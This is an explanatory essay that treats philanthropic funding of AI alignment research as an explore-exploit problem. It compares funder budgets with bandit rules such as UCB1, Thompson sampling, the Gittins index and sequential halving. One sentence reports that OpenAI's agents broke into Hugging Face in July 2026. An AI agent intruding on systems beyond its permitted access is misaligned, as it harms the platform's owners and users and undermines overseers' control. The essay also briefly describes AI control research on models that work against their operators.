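# Funding AI alignment research as an explore-exploit problem

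## The funder's problem and its basic terms

AI alignment research is the part of AI safety that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which announced a large grant round in 2025, describes the danger that AI systems "might pursue goals that no one gave them" and harm people in the process. Researchers have many ideas for preventing this, most of them speculative, and philanthropists pay for much of the work outside the AI companies. A philanthropist has to choose among ideas that may not visibly succeed or fail for years, learn from the ones already under way, and eventually stop funding some of them. Statisticians and computer scientists study choices of this kind as explore-exploit problems.

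### Agendas and grantmakers

An agenda is a line of alignment research with its own central idea, which researchers usually pursue through many projects. For its 2025 round Open Philanthropy sorted technical safety research into 21 directions and offered about a hundred example projects. Three agendas give an idea of the range:

- Interpretability: reading a model's internal computations well enough to say what the model is doing and why.
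- AI control: assuming that a model may be working against its operators, and building monitoring and restrictions that would hold anyway.
- Theoretical alignment: looking for mathematical arguments about how a trained system will behave in situations where nobody has tested it.

Well-informed people disagree sharply about the value of particular research directions. In May 2026 the researcher Dan Braun praised colleagues who had taken risks on ambitious directions, and regretted that jobs and funding rewarded the opposite (Braun 2026, *Dan Braun's Shortform*, LessWrong). Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that the most ambitious interpretability research had probably been bad for the field overall, because the people who worked on it could have done something else. Shlegeris is hardly a neutral judge, since Redwood pioneered AI control, a rival agenda, but few people who know enough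 to judge are neutral.

A grantmaker decides, or recommends, where a donor's money goes. Julian Hazell's *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) draws on his two and a half years at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Grantmakers read and investigate incoming proposals, then write recommendations for senior colleagues. Besides accepting or rejecting a proposal, they can ask for a bigger budget, drop one strand of the work, or make the second half of the money depend on results. They also create new proposals by describing an organization the field lacks and pitching it to possible founders. Hazell also spent about a third of his time on advice, memos and introductions.

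AI safety grantmakers decide mostly by judgement, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. They combine personal rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar past grants, and seldom base a decision on a cost-effectiveness calculation. Any formal rule for allocating the money has to produce better decisions than this approach.

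### The money and the people who direct it

80,000 Hours estimates that donors gave about $9 million to AI safety work in 2017. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) reports that the organization committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The organization committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

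Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the funding platform of that name keeps up to date, covers 13 funders. These are its figures as of November 1, 2026, many of them best guesses from public information:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected for 2026 | Staff (full-time equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 3 |
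| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | 18 |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | 10 |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32M | about $138M | 11 |
| Total | about $566M | about $1,850M | about 140 |

The totals are rough because some funders give through others, so some money is counted twice, and because the figures include policy, security and training as well as alignment research. Coefficient accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. The other rows are also less independent than they look, because Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune is the main source of Coefficient's money, is paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round and helping to fund Lightcone Commons, a new pooled scheme that is one of the seven smaller funders.

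The staff column includes operations and communications staff. In March 2026, Hazell estimated that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, or perhaps 70 to 90 with program leaders and advisers. Hazell spent twenty minutes on the estimate and has low confidence in it. If it is roughly right, each grantmaker is responsible for about $30 million to $60 million of the money expected in 2026.

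Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main constraint. Its approval process also suggests a shortage, since a typical grant there now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator. Hazell saw proposals that were plausibly good enough sit in a queue or fail because nobody had time to evaluate them. Hazell was writing to recruit grantmakers, and 80,000 Hours, which makes the same case, discloses that Coefficient is its main funder, so both have reasons to stress the shortage. A small grant to an unfamiliar agenda can take as much staff time to evaluate as the renewal of a large one, so a funder who wants to explore needs staff time as well as money.

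### Dependence on AI share prices

Future funding is uncertain, and much of it depends on what AI companies are worth. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported a forecast by Alexander Berger, Coefficient's CEO, that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American giving to all causes. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, pointed out that the forecast assumed Anthropic and OpenAI would both go public.

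Anthropic did so on November 19, 2026. Canelakes (2026) calculates in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that its charitable fund, its employees' pledged shares and its matching gifts were worth about $156 billion at $95 a share, and about $144 billion at the closing price four days later. This money, too, is for all causes, and AI safety will get an unknown share of it. The company's seven founders have also promised 80% of their own shares, but the promise is not binding. Most of the money is not yet available, because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

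The shares traded below their offer price on November 24 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). On December 4 they reached a record $124.17, then fell to $114.44 by 9:47 that morning, according to the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 (*Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%*, 2026).

Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked about five knowledgeable people how likely the leading AI companies were to lose roughly 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One passed on an AI model's answer of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that the field's older donors, including Moskovitz, are heavily exposed to AI too. A commenter wondered how much this matters, since safety money may be worth less if AI stalls. That is a fair point overall, but it doesn't help a research group that loses its funding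 halfway through a three-year plan.

### Exploring, exploiting and the bandit problem

A gardener has one bed for tomatoes. Her usual variety gives 10 kilos a season. A neighbor recommends another, which might give 14 kilos but more probably gives 7, and one harvest would show which. If she plants her usual variety, she is exploiting, which means spending on the option that now looks best. If she plants the neighbor's, she is exploring, which means spending on an option to learn about it.

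Her decision each spring is a bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options of unknown value and learns only about the ones they choose. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, and each option is called an arm. In alignment funding, the arms are research agendas.

Regret is the shortfall against always having chosen the best option. Suppose the new variety does give 14 kilos a season, and the gardener first tries it in the third of five seasons and then stays with it. She harvests 62 kilos over the five seasons but could have harvested 70, so her regret is 8 kilos.

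The horizon is how much time or money she has left to use what she learns. If she has five seasons left, trying the new variety in the first risks 3 kilos once for a chance to gain 4 extra kilos in each of the five. The trial raises her expected harvest if she thinks the new variety has more than about a 13% chance of being the good one. In her last season before she moves house, the trial can gain her 4 kilos only once, so that chance would have to be more than about 43%.

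She could also count the flowers in June. The flower count is a proxy signal, something she can observe early that stands in for the result she cares about. It is usually a decent guide to the fruit, but sometimes a bad one. In research, the usual proxy signals are citations or a laboratory's adoption of a technique.

### Deep uncertainty

The gardener faces ordinary risk because she knows the possible harvests and can reliably estimate the odds of each by asking enough other growers. Under deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on the odds, have no reason to trust them, or cannot even list the possible outcomes.

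Alignment funding has both problems. Nobody has a record of which past agendas did or did not make very capable AI safe, so funders cannot base probabilities on past success rates, and an estimate that interpretability has a 5% or a 30% chance of success is somebody's opinion. The list of possible outcomes is also incomplete. Coefficient supported Redwood Research for its research agendas. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI turned to Redwood as one of two outside groups to investigate. Early grant write-ups probably did not list that benefit, let alone give it a probability. A funder can still use numbers under deep uncertainty, but a precise answer from a formula will be no better than the guesses used to calculate it.

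### How alignment funding departs from the textbook

Almost none of the assumptions in the textbook explore-exploit problem hold for a funder of alignment research. In the textbook version, a player pulls the arms of a few slot machines thousands of times and sees each result at once. The machines never change or respond to how she plays, and she can continue more or less indefinitely.

Funders make few decisions, so methods that rely on averaging over many tries have little data to work with. Manifund counts 232 grants by Coefficient in 2025, but these cover policy and training as well as research, which leaves a handful of decisions a year for any one agenda. Most other funders make far fewer grants.

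Results from alignment grants come late. In August 2023, four people with budgets from Manifund put $143,000 into a new research group called Timaeus. According to Manifund, three years later the group had merged into Resolution, an alignment organization to which Coefficient gave $160 million. Manifund chose this example because it went well and uses it to raise money, so it illustrates the delay but not how often such grants succeed. A bigger grant is also only a proxy signal, because it shows that another funder was impressed but not whether the research will work.

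The options also change while the funder looks elsewhere. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who left a major laboratory to start an organization with Coefficient's money. Both had other offers, and the chance to fund them would probably have disappeared if Coefficient had decided more slowly. Funders can also create new options. Through Project Tailwind, a call for founders that opened in September 2026, Coefficient offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million for organizations that mostly do not exist yet.

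Applicants can also adapt to what they think a funder wants. They may skew what they tell it, and 80,000 Hours warns that they may mistake a grantmaker's passing remark for a condition of funding. If a fund is known for renewing projects that show quick results, it will soon receive proposals that promise quick results, and the more openly it states its rule, the sooner this will happen. Braun's complaint about ambition describes one form the damage could take.

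Finally, the funder may face a deadline. Emily Oehlsen, who leads Coefficient's work on AI and biosecurity, wrote in the September post that AI capable of transforming society may arrive within the next few years, and the organization has a team that plans only for that case. Oehlsen is unsure of the timing and thinks most of the work is worth doing even if the wait is long. As in the gardener's case, a near deadline favors exploiting. The expected growth in funds favors exploring, because a lesson that costs one million dollars now could steer a hundred million in 2028. Which consideration matters more depends largely on whether the money arrives before the deadline, and nobody knows when either will come.

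### An example fund

Suppose a fund has $40 million to spend on alignment research over four yearly rounds, and 16 candidate agendas. The $10 million it spends each round is about 0.5% of what Manifund's 13 funders expect to give in 2026.

An even split would give each agenda $625,000 a round. If that is enough to produce an informative result within a year, the fund can try all 16 agendas in the first round and still have $30 million to spend based on what it learns. If a fair trial costs $2.5 million, each round can fund only four, so trying every agenda once would take all four rounds and leave no money to exploit the results.

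## Setting up the choice as a bandit problem

Before the example fund can use a bandit rule, it has to decide what its arms are, what counts as a success, and how much a result on one arm should change its opinion of the others. The rules are short formulas, and most of the judgement goes into these decisions.

### Choosing the arms

A funder could treat each agenda, research team, or project as an arm. The funder pays for projects, but they make poor arms. Most get a single grant, so the funder learns from the result too late to use it on that project. The best-known bandit rules also need some evidence on every arm before they can compare them. If the fund divided its 16 agendas into 160 projects, trying each project once at $250,000 would use up the whole $40 million.

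Arms can also be too broad. Suppose interpretability contains two lines of work, one that succeeds 60% of the time and one that succeeds 10% of the time, and the fund splits its grants evenly between them. Its overall success rate for interpretability will be about 35%. A rule that compares only overall rates will move money to another agenda with a steady 45%, and away from the line that succeeds 60% of the time. The overall rate can also change when neither line's success rate has, for instance because the weaker line starts to attract more applicants.

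Teams are an appealing choice of arm because a good team keeps its skills when it changes agenda, but a team's record is hard to separate from its agenda's record. If an agenda has succeeded in four of eight grants, and one team produced all four successes, the fund has learned something about that team and perhaps very little about the agenda. To tell the two apart, the fund would need to see that team work on another agenda, or other good teams work on the same one, and in a small field it may see neither.

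Treating each research agenda as an arm is a reasonable compromise. A funder can check how it has grouped projects by considering how one project's failure would change its expectations for others. If the failure would not lower its expectations for other projects in the same arm, the arm is too broad. If it would lower them just as much for projects in a different arm, the two arms probably belong together.

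### Choosing the reward

In the textbook problem, each pull gives a success or a failure, or a number between 0 and 1. An alignment funder wants to lower the risk from AI, but it can't observe that grant by grant, so it has to count something else, and the choice of measure favors some agendas over others. For example, a careful experiment showing that a monitoring technique does not work is a success if the fund counts clear answers and a failure if it counts working techniques. If the fund counts clear answers, an agenda could build up an excellent record even though every answer was discouraging. A fund could avoid this by recording separately whether the team answered its question and whether the answer made the agenda more promising. Only the second record belongs in a bandit rule whose arms are agendas.

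Counting successes also treats them all as equal. Suppose a theoretical agenda has a 1-in-20 chance of producing a result worth 30 ordinary ones. Each grant is then worth 1.5 ordinary successes on average, three times as much as a grant to an agenda that produces an ordinary success half the time. On a simple count, though, the theoretical agenda looks ten times worse. The fund could give bigger results higher scores, but under deep uncertainty someone would have to guess whether a result is worth 3, 30 or 300 ordinary ones. Many results also come too late to inform the next round, so the fund would often have to score proxy signals instead.

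### Sharing information between arms

In textbook bandit problems, the arms are usually independent, so pulling one teaches the player nothing about the others. But alignment agendas often share assumptions, such as that findings about today's models will carry over to more capable ones. A result that undermines a shared assumption should lower a funder's expectations for every agenda that depends on it.

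*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a problem with this structure, in which a commuter wants to find the fastest route to work. There may be far too many routes to try each one, but the routes share roads, so every trip teaches her about all the other routes that use the same roads. A funder can similarly describe each project by its parts, such as its team, method and assumptions, and learn about those parts. This reduces the problem of defining arms too narrowly, because the funder can use evidence from related projects to assess one that has never had a grant. The drawback is that somebody has to decide which projects are related.

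Failures are harder to share because a failure may be due to a bad idea or a hard problem. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a problem-solver who divides effort among approaches without knowing how good each one is or how hard the problem is. As an invented example, suppose a funder thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and any given agenda is equally likely to be a good idea or a bad one. A good idea succeeds within a year 80% of the time if the problem is easy and 20% of the time if it is hard, and a bad idea never succeeds. Each agenda then starts with a 25% chance of success in a year. After one agenda fails, its chance in the following year falls to about 11%. The chance for a second, untried agenda falls from 25% to 22%, because the problem now looks harder.

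Wu's problem-solver also has to spend effort thinking up approaches before trying them, which is closer to the funder's position than choosing from a fixed row of slot machines.

### UCB1

The simplest way to choose is greedily, by funding whichever agenda has the best record so far. Suppose agenda A has had 4 successes in 8 grants and agenda B has had 0 successes in 2. A greedy funder gives the next grant to A, and will probably never find out whether B was just unlucky. Russo and colleagues simulated a greedy player 10,000 times on three arms with true success rates of 90%, 80% and 70%, and the player sometimes settled permanently on one of the worse arms. For example, after two early successes on the worst arm, the player's estimate of that arm's success rate never fell far enough for it to switch to another.

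UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002, gives each arm a bonus for being unfamiliar. UCB stands for upper confidence bound. The player first pulls every arm once, and from then on pulls the arm with the highest score, which *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) gives as:

score = success rate so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of pulls so far, n is the number of pulls of this arm, and ln is the natural logarithm. *Regret lower bounds and extended Upper Confidence Bounds policies* (2011) describes the success rate as the exploitation term and the square root as the exploration term. The exploration term shrinks as the player pulls the arm and slowly grows while the player pulls other arms.

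After ten grants, 2 ln t is about 4.61. Agenda A scores 0.50 + √(4.61/8), which is 1.26. Agenda B scores 0 + √(4.61/2), which is 1.52, so UCB1 funds B. If B fails again, its score falls to 1.26 while A's rises to 1.27, and the next grant goes to A.

Both scores are above 1, although no agenda can succeed more than 100% of the time. With so few grants, the bound is too loose to mean much, and the size of the bonuses decides which agenda gets funded. Cutting both bonuses by 35% would send the grant to A. Auer and colleagues also proposed a variant, UCB1-Tuned, that accounts for how much each arm's results vary. They said it worked better in practice but gave no guarantee for it. It scores A at 0.77 and B at 0.54, so it funds A.

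UCB1's own guarantee doesn't help at this scale. After t pulls, its expected regret is at most

8 Σ (ln t / Δ) + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δ

where Δ is the gap between a worse arm's success rate and the best arm's, and the sums run over all the worse arms. With two agendas, a gap of 0.3 and 40 grants, the formula promises that the fund will lose no more than about 100 successes. Giving all 40 grants to the worse agenda would lose only 12. The guarantee starts to rule anything out at about 570 grants.

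### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling dates from 1933, when its inventor proposed it for dividing patients between two treatments in clinical trials. It replaces the bonus with a random draw from what the player currently believes. For arms that either succeed or fail, Russo and colleagues describe a procedure that a funder could follow in this way:

1. For each agenda, take the number of successes plus one and the number of failures plus one. Adding the ones is equivalent to starting with the belief that every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely.
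2. Use the two numbers to define a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each success rate now is.
3. Draw one success rate at random from each agenda's curve.
4. Fund the agenda with the highest draw, then add the result to its count.

Agenda A's numbers are 5 and 5, so its curve is centered on 50%. Agenda B's are 1 and 3, which gives a wide curve with an average of 25%. The chance that B's draw beats A's is (5 × 6 × 7) / (10 × 11 × 12), or about 16%. This is also the probability, given the fund's beliefs, that B is the better agenda. If the fund were making ten grants at once, it would on average give one or two of them to B. UCB1 would need an adjustment to split a batch like this, because it always selects a single agenda.

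A common alternative is to be greedy most of the time and choose completely at random in a fixed share of cases. Russo and colleagues show why this wastes trials. In their example, a player has tried one arm 1,000 times with 600 successes, a second 1,000 times with 400 successes, and a third only a few times, with an estimated success rate of 40%. Random exploration tries the second arm as often as the third, even though the second has almost no chance of being the best. Thompson sampling chooses the three arms with probabilities of about 82%, 0% and 18%.

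The answer depends on the fund's starting belief, especially when the record is short. If the fund began by expecting one success in ten grants, represented as one imaginary success and nine imaginary failures for each agenda, B's chance of getting the next grant would fall from 16% to 6%.

### The Gittins index

John Gittins, a British researcher in applied probability, wrote his doctoral thesis on allocating resources in chemical research and later solved an important version of the bandit problem exactly. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) explains his solution as comparing each uncertain option with a certain one that would be equally attractive.

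They illustrate it with boxes. A player already holds a prize worth 10 and can pay 1 to open either of two closed boxes. She can open both but keep only the best prize. Box 1 has a one-in-two chance of containing 14, and box 2 has a one-in-five chance of containing 18. Each is otherwise empty. A box's index is the value, G, of the prize in hand at which opening the box would just break even. Solving ½ × (14 − G) = 1 gives 12 for box 1, and solving ⅕ × (18 − G) = 1 gives 13 for box 2. Box 2 has the higher index, so she should open it first, even though its contents are worth 3.6 on average and box 1's are worth 7. If box 2 is empty, she can still open box 1. This order is worth 11.4 on average after costs, and the reverse order is worth 11.3. The difference is small here, but Scully and Terenin note that in other cases a player who looks only one step ahead can lose far more. Similarly, a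 funder choosing between two cheap pilot studies may do better to start with the one less likely to succeed if its potential payoff is larger.

An agenda that can succeed repeatedly needs a longer calculation, because the funder has to weigh present successes against future ones. *Lecture 5* (Goel and Goodman, 2009), a set of Stanford course notes, does this with a discount factor, θ. A success in the next period is worth θ successes now. As a rough rule, someone planning T periods ahead should set θ to 1 − 1/T. For the fund's four rounds, this gives 0.75.

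The agenda is then set against an imaginary reference arm whose success rate, p, the funder knows exactly. Funding the reference arm forever is worth p / (1 − θ). Let α and β be the agenda's successes plus one and failures plus one, as in Thompson sampling. The value of having both options is:

V(α, β) = the larger of p / (1 − θ) and α/(α+β) + θ × [α/(α+β) × V(α+1, β) + β/(α+β) × V(α, β+1)]

The index is the lowest p at which the funder would be just as happy to take the reference arm immediately.

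A short calculation approximates the index of agenda B, which has α = 1 and β = 3. Suppose the fund tries B once more, stays with it if it succeeds and moves to the reference arm if it fails. The trial has a 25% chance of success, and a success would raise B's estimated rate to 40%. The fund breaks even when (0.25 − p) + 0.75 × (0.40 − p) = 0, which gives p = 0.314. Allowing the fund to switch again later raises this to 0.318, the value in Gittins' 1979 table, which *Gittens Index* (2019), an online explainer with a misspelled title, reprints. Agenda A's index must be at least 0.50, because the fund can expect that rate if it keeps funding A. Under the Gittins rule, the fund therefore chooses A.

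Calculating the index is no longer an obstacle. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, published free software that computed it for 5,151 possible records of successes and failures in just over four minutes. Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, proved that the index becomes a kind of upper confidence bound when the player is very patient and rewards follow a bell curve.

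A bigger obstacle is that alignment agendas break the rule's assumptions. The rule is optimal when arms are independent and an arm changes only when the player pulls it, but agendas rest on shared premises, and other funders keep supporting work on them. Scully and Terenin point out that the index often performs well even where nobody can prove that it is optimal. It is therefore a sensible way for a funder to compare two agendas, though small differences between their index values aren't reliable.

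### Sequential halving

UCB1, Thompson sampling and the Gittins index are all designed to collect successes along the way. Sequential halving, which Karnin and colleagues introduced in 2013, is instead designed to produce the best possible guess about which arm is best once a fixed budget is spent. *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023) calls it near-optimal for this purpose when results from all the arms are equally noisy, and extends it to arms whose noise differs.

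The player divides the budget equally among the rounds, divides each round's money equally among the surviving arms, and drops the worse half at the end of the round. *A Batch Sequential Halving Algorithm without Performance Degradation* (2024) gives the formula. With a total budget T and n arms at the start, each surviving arm gets

T / (number of surviving arms × log₂ n)

in each round, rounded down to a whole number of pulls. The number of rounds is log₂ n, which for 16 agendas is 4. That matches the example fund's four years.

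| Round | Agendas funded | Each receives | Total for the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | $625,000 | $10M |
| 2 | 8 | $1.25M | $10M |
| 3 | 4 | $2.5M | $10M |
| 4 | 2 | $5M | $10M |

The two finalists each receive $9.375 million over the four years, while the eight agendas eliminated first receive $5 million in total. The fund ends up with one agenda to recommend to anyone with more money to spend.

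This rule suits a grantmaker because decisions come once a year, the survivors work in parallel, and applicants can easily understand it. Its weakness is that the first cut uses the least evidence. Suppose that $625,000 buys one pass-or-fail result, that the best agenda passes 60% of the time, and that the other 15 pass 30% of the time. If the fund breaks ties at random, it will drop the best agenda in the first round about 29% of the time. If a fair trial costs $2.5 million, no agenda receives that much in a single round until the third, when the fund has already dropped 12 of the 16.

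A single winner may also be the wrong aim, because some agendas complement each other and a funder may be content to find several good ones. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) analyzes the same procedure for the more modest goal of returning an arm close to the best. A fund that wanted a portfolio could stop halving at four agendas and spend the budget for the last two rounds on those four.

### How protein laboratories chose their experiments

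Few people have studied whether research organizations behave like bandit players, because few organizations record every choice they make. Zhuo's *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff* uses records from laboratories that did. They were part of the Protein Structure Initiative, on which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent $1.3 billion between 2000 and 2015 to work out the three-dimensional shapes of protein molecules. Each molecule was a project, and a laboratory could run any number of experimental trials on it. The records cover 961,260 trials on 335,553 molecules, and 98% of the trials failed.

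Zhuo studied the four largest laboratories, which ran 85% of the trials. The laboratories predicted each molecule's chance of success with machine-learning models trained on their past trials and on hundreds of molecular properties, so a failure on one molecule lowered the estimate for similar ones. Program officers and a laboratory coordinator told Zhuo that the laboratories then chose their trials by rough judgement, without a formal algorithm. Zhuo rebuilt the predictions day by day and tested which of ten decision rules best reproduced the laboratories' choices from 2005 onward.

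A version of UCB1 fitted best at all four laboratories. It added a bonus that shrank as a molecule received more trials and subtracted a penalty that grew with the time since its last trial. To check the fit, Zhuo estimated the rule on early years and tested it on later ones. The rule assigned an average probability of 73% to 87% to the trials the laboratories ran, and less than 1% to those they passed over. Skilled people who had never been told to follow UCB1 were acting much as if they did. This is mildly reassuring about the judgment of grantmakers, whom a funder might consider replacing with a formula.

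Zhuo then simulated what each laboratory would have gained by switching to another rule from 2005 to 2015. Under one alternative, explore-then-commit, the laboratory tries each new project once and then funds greedily. The table below rescales Zhuo's totals so that 100 is the reward under the laboratory's own fitted rule.

| Rule | California | Illinois | New Jersey | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
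| Greedy | 125 | 29 | 35 | −3 |
| Gittins index (approximate) | 110 | 58 | 63 | 6 |
| Thompson sampling | 121 | 71 | 74 | 54 |
| Explore-then-commit | 128 | 57 | 54 | 63 |

At the Californian laboratory, explore-then-commit would have raised the total by 28%. At the other three, no alternative beat what the laboratory was already doing. Zhuo writes that greedy rules consistently underperformed, but at the Californian laboratory the greedy rule came second and beat the fitted rule by 25%. Zhuo can't explain why the laboratories differ, and warns that the New York records contain many dating errors.

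The comparison also favors the fitted rule. Zhuo scored every simulation by the laboratory's own priorities, and inferred those priorities by fitting the UCB1-like rule to its choices. The alternatives were rules a laboratory could have adopted without tuning. The University of Michigan, where Zhuo works, lists the study as under major revision at *Management Science*.

Two further simulations bear on how much a funder should explore. *Exploit or Explore* (Zhuo, 2022), an earlier version of the study, estimated that the laboratories would have produced 51% fewer structures and 57% fewer citations if they had not explored at all. In the later version, when Zhuo gave the laboratories perfect knowledge of each molecule's chance of success, greedy choice did very well and roughly doubled the rewards in several cases. When Zhuo added errors to that knowledge, the greedy results at three laboratories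 fell sharply, while the exploring rules lost much less. An alignment funder's estimates are surely less accurate than any of these.

The protein laboratories' problem was easier in almost every other way. Everyone agreed on whether a trial had produced a structure. The NIH published its criteria for valuing structures, and a second success on the same molecule had no value. Trials were cheap enough for the Californian laboratory to run about 65 a day, so in four days it made as many decisions as Coefficient Giving made grants in 2025. Results arrived in time to guide the next choices, and proteins don't adapt to the selection rule as grant applicants do.

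### How automated research agents allocate effort

AI systems that do research on their own now face the same choice, because they can propose more experiments than they can run. *PRIMESCIENTIST* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats the allocation of effort as a bandit-like problem with a fixed budget, measured in the tokens (units of text) that the underlying model reads and writes. One part of the system drafts research plans and revises them based on results, which produces a branching tree of related plans. Another part writes the code, runs the experiments and analyzes the results. Both parts draw on the same budget.

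The system scores a branch by averaging the results of all the plans in it, so related plans share evidence. It then picks among branches at random, with weights that depend on how much money is left:

weight = (average score)^α, where α = 1 / (share of the budget remaining), up to a maximum of 10

Suppose one branch averages 0.6 and another 0.3. At the start α is 1, and the better branch has a two-in-three chance of being picked. With half the budget left, α is 2 and the chance is 80%. With a quarter left, it is 94%. Exploration decreases as the budget runs down, so nobody has to decide in advance when to stop exploring.

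Yu and colleagues compared PrimeScientist with AutoResearch, a simpler system that keeps refining its current best attempt. Both used OpenAI's GPT-5 and the same token budget. On 12 tasks that asked the systems to rediscover known findings in AI research, PrimeScientist's average score was 10.3% higher (0.774 against 0.702), and it made 50.6% fewer attempts (13.3 against 27). Much of the gain in score came from one task, without which the averages are 0.753 and 0.727. On eight programming and optimization tasks, PrimeScientist again scored higher overall, but the whole difference came from a single task on which AutoResearch scored zero. PrimeScientist reduced the number of attempts more consistently, making fewer on 23 of the 24 tasks in the full evaluation.

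These comparisons test the whole system, including its planner. To isolate the allocation rule, Yu and colleagues changed only that rule and compared the results on eight tasks. Their adaptive rule averaged 0.598, greedy choice 0.563, and random choice 0.546. UCT, which applies UCB1's bonus to a tree of options, averaged 0.551, barely above random choice. Each figure comes from one run per task. In a repeat with a smaller model, six tasks, and two or three runs per rule, the adaptive rule averaged 0.537, a nearly greedy version 0.507, and random choice 0.502. The adaptive rule scored highest on three of the six tasks.

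The gains from a better rule are therefore modest even where a benchmark scores every attempt as soon as it ends. Immediate scoring is possible on the research tasks because people already know the answers. A funder could get many more attempts at open alignment questions for the same money from agents than from human teams, but someone would still have to judge whether each attempt succeeded.

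## Deciding how much to spend on exploration

The bandit rules help a funder choose which agenda to try next, but the share of the budget that should go to trying new agendas depends mostly on factors the formulas don't include, beginning with the funder's goals.

### Many gains or one success

Suppose a fund can pay for ten research projects. It could put all ten into a favored agenda whose central idea has a 20% chance of being sound. If the idea is sound, all ten projects succeed, and if not, none do. Or it could put one project into each of ten untried agendas, each with an independent 5% chance of success.

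The favored agenda produces two successes on average, compared with half a success from the ten untried agendas combined, so a funder who wants the most total successes should concentrate on the favored one. But the untried agendas together have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of producing at least one success, compared with 20% for the favored agenda. If the funder needs just one agenda to work, it should spread the money across the untried ones.

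Some goals in alignment research need only one success, while others benefit from several. Researchers need to find a general way of training aligned systems only once, so a second one would add little. Several monitoring techniques can be more useful than one, because each may catch failures that the others miss. A funder can pursue both kinds of goal, but it should know which kind a given grant serves.

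The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a small grantmaker, practices hits-based giving, which means accepting a high risk of failure when success would be very valuable. In *Our grantmaking process*, it compares this approach to venture capital. The comparison doesn't quite fit a funder who needs only one success, because a venture capitalist profits from every hit and so has good reason to keep investing in whatever looks like a winner.

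The 40% figure also assumes that a tenth of the money is enough to give each agenda a 5% chance of success. If it gives each only a 2.5% chance, the chance of at least one success falls to 22%, barely higher than the favored agenda's.

### Agendas that fail together

Suppose the ten untried agendas all depend on one assumption, which has a 30% chance of being true. If each agenda has a one-in-six chance of success when the assumption holds and none when it fails, its overall chance is still 5%. The expected number of successes is still 0.5, but the chance of at least one is now 0.3 × (1 − (5/6)¹⁰), or about 25%.

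Adding more agendas of the same kind barely helps. Twenty independent agendas at 5% would give a 64% chance of at least one success, but twenty that share the assumption give 29%, and no number of them can give more than 30%. Varying the assumptions helps more. If five of the ten agendas depend on one assumption with a 30% chance of being true, and the other five depend on an unrelated assumption with the same chance, the chance of at least one success is about 33%. A funder who judges diversity by the number of agendas may therefore think its portfolio is much more diverse than it is.

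One advantage of a shared assumption is that a single cheap experiment might show early on whether it is true. If it is, the fund backs the ten agendas that depend on it and has an 84% chance of at least one success. If it isn't, the fund backs ten independent agendas and has a 40% chance. Running the experiment before choosing gives an overall chance of about 53%, which is higher than either portfolio offers without it. Such decisive experiments are probably rare, but a funder has reason to look for them before paying for ten separate trials.

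### Weitzman's rule and risky options

A funder who needs one good agenda still has to decide which to look at first and when to stop looking. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) solved this problem for a searcher who pays a fee to learn what each option is worth. The index, or break-even value, that Scully and Terenin calculated for their closed boxes is Weitzman's reservation price. The searcher examines options in order of reservation price, highest first, and stops when the best one found is worth at least as much as the highest remaining reservation price.

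Suppose a funder can afford to scale up only one agenda, and can pilot any candidate at a cost of 1. A steady agenda is worth 5 or 7, with equal odds. A speculative one has a one-in-four chance of being worth 20 and is otherwise worthless. The steady agenda is worth more on average, 6 against 5, but its reservation price is 5, while the speculative agenda's is 16, since ¼ × (20 − 16) = 1. The funder should therefore pilot the speculative agenda first, and can skip the second pilot if the speculative agenda turns out to be worth 20.

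The speculative agenda's reservation price is high entirely because its possible values are spread out. An agenda certain to be worth 5 has a reservation price of 4, while one with an even chance of 10 or nothing has the same average value but a reservation price of 8. A searcher who keeps only the best result can ignore the bad ones, so a wider range of outcomes makes an option more worth examining.

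This advantage disappears when the gains from every agenda add up. A funder who wants the largest total gain and has money for only one of the two should choose the steady agenda, because 6 is more than 5.

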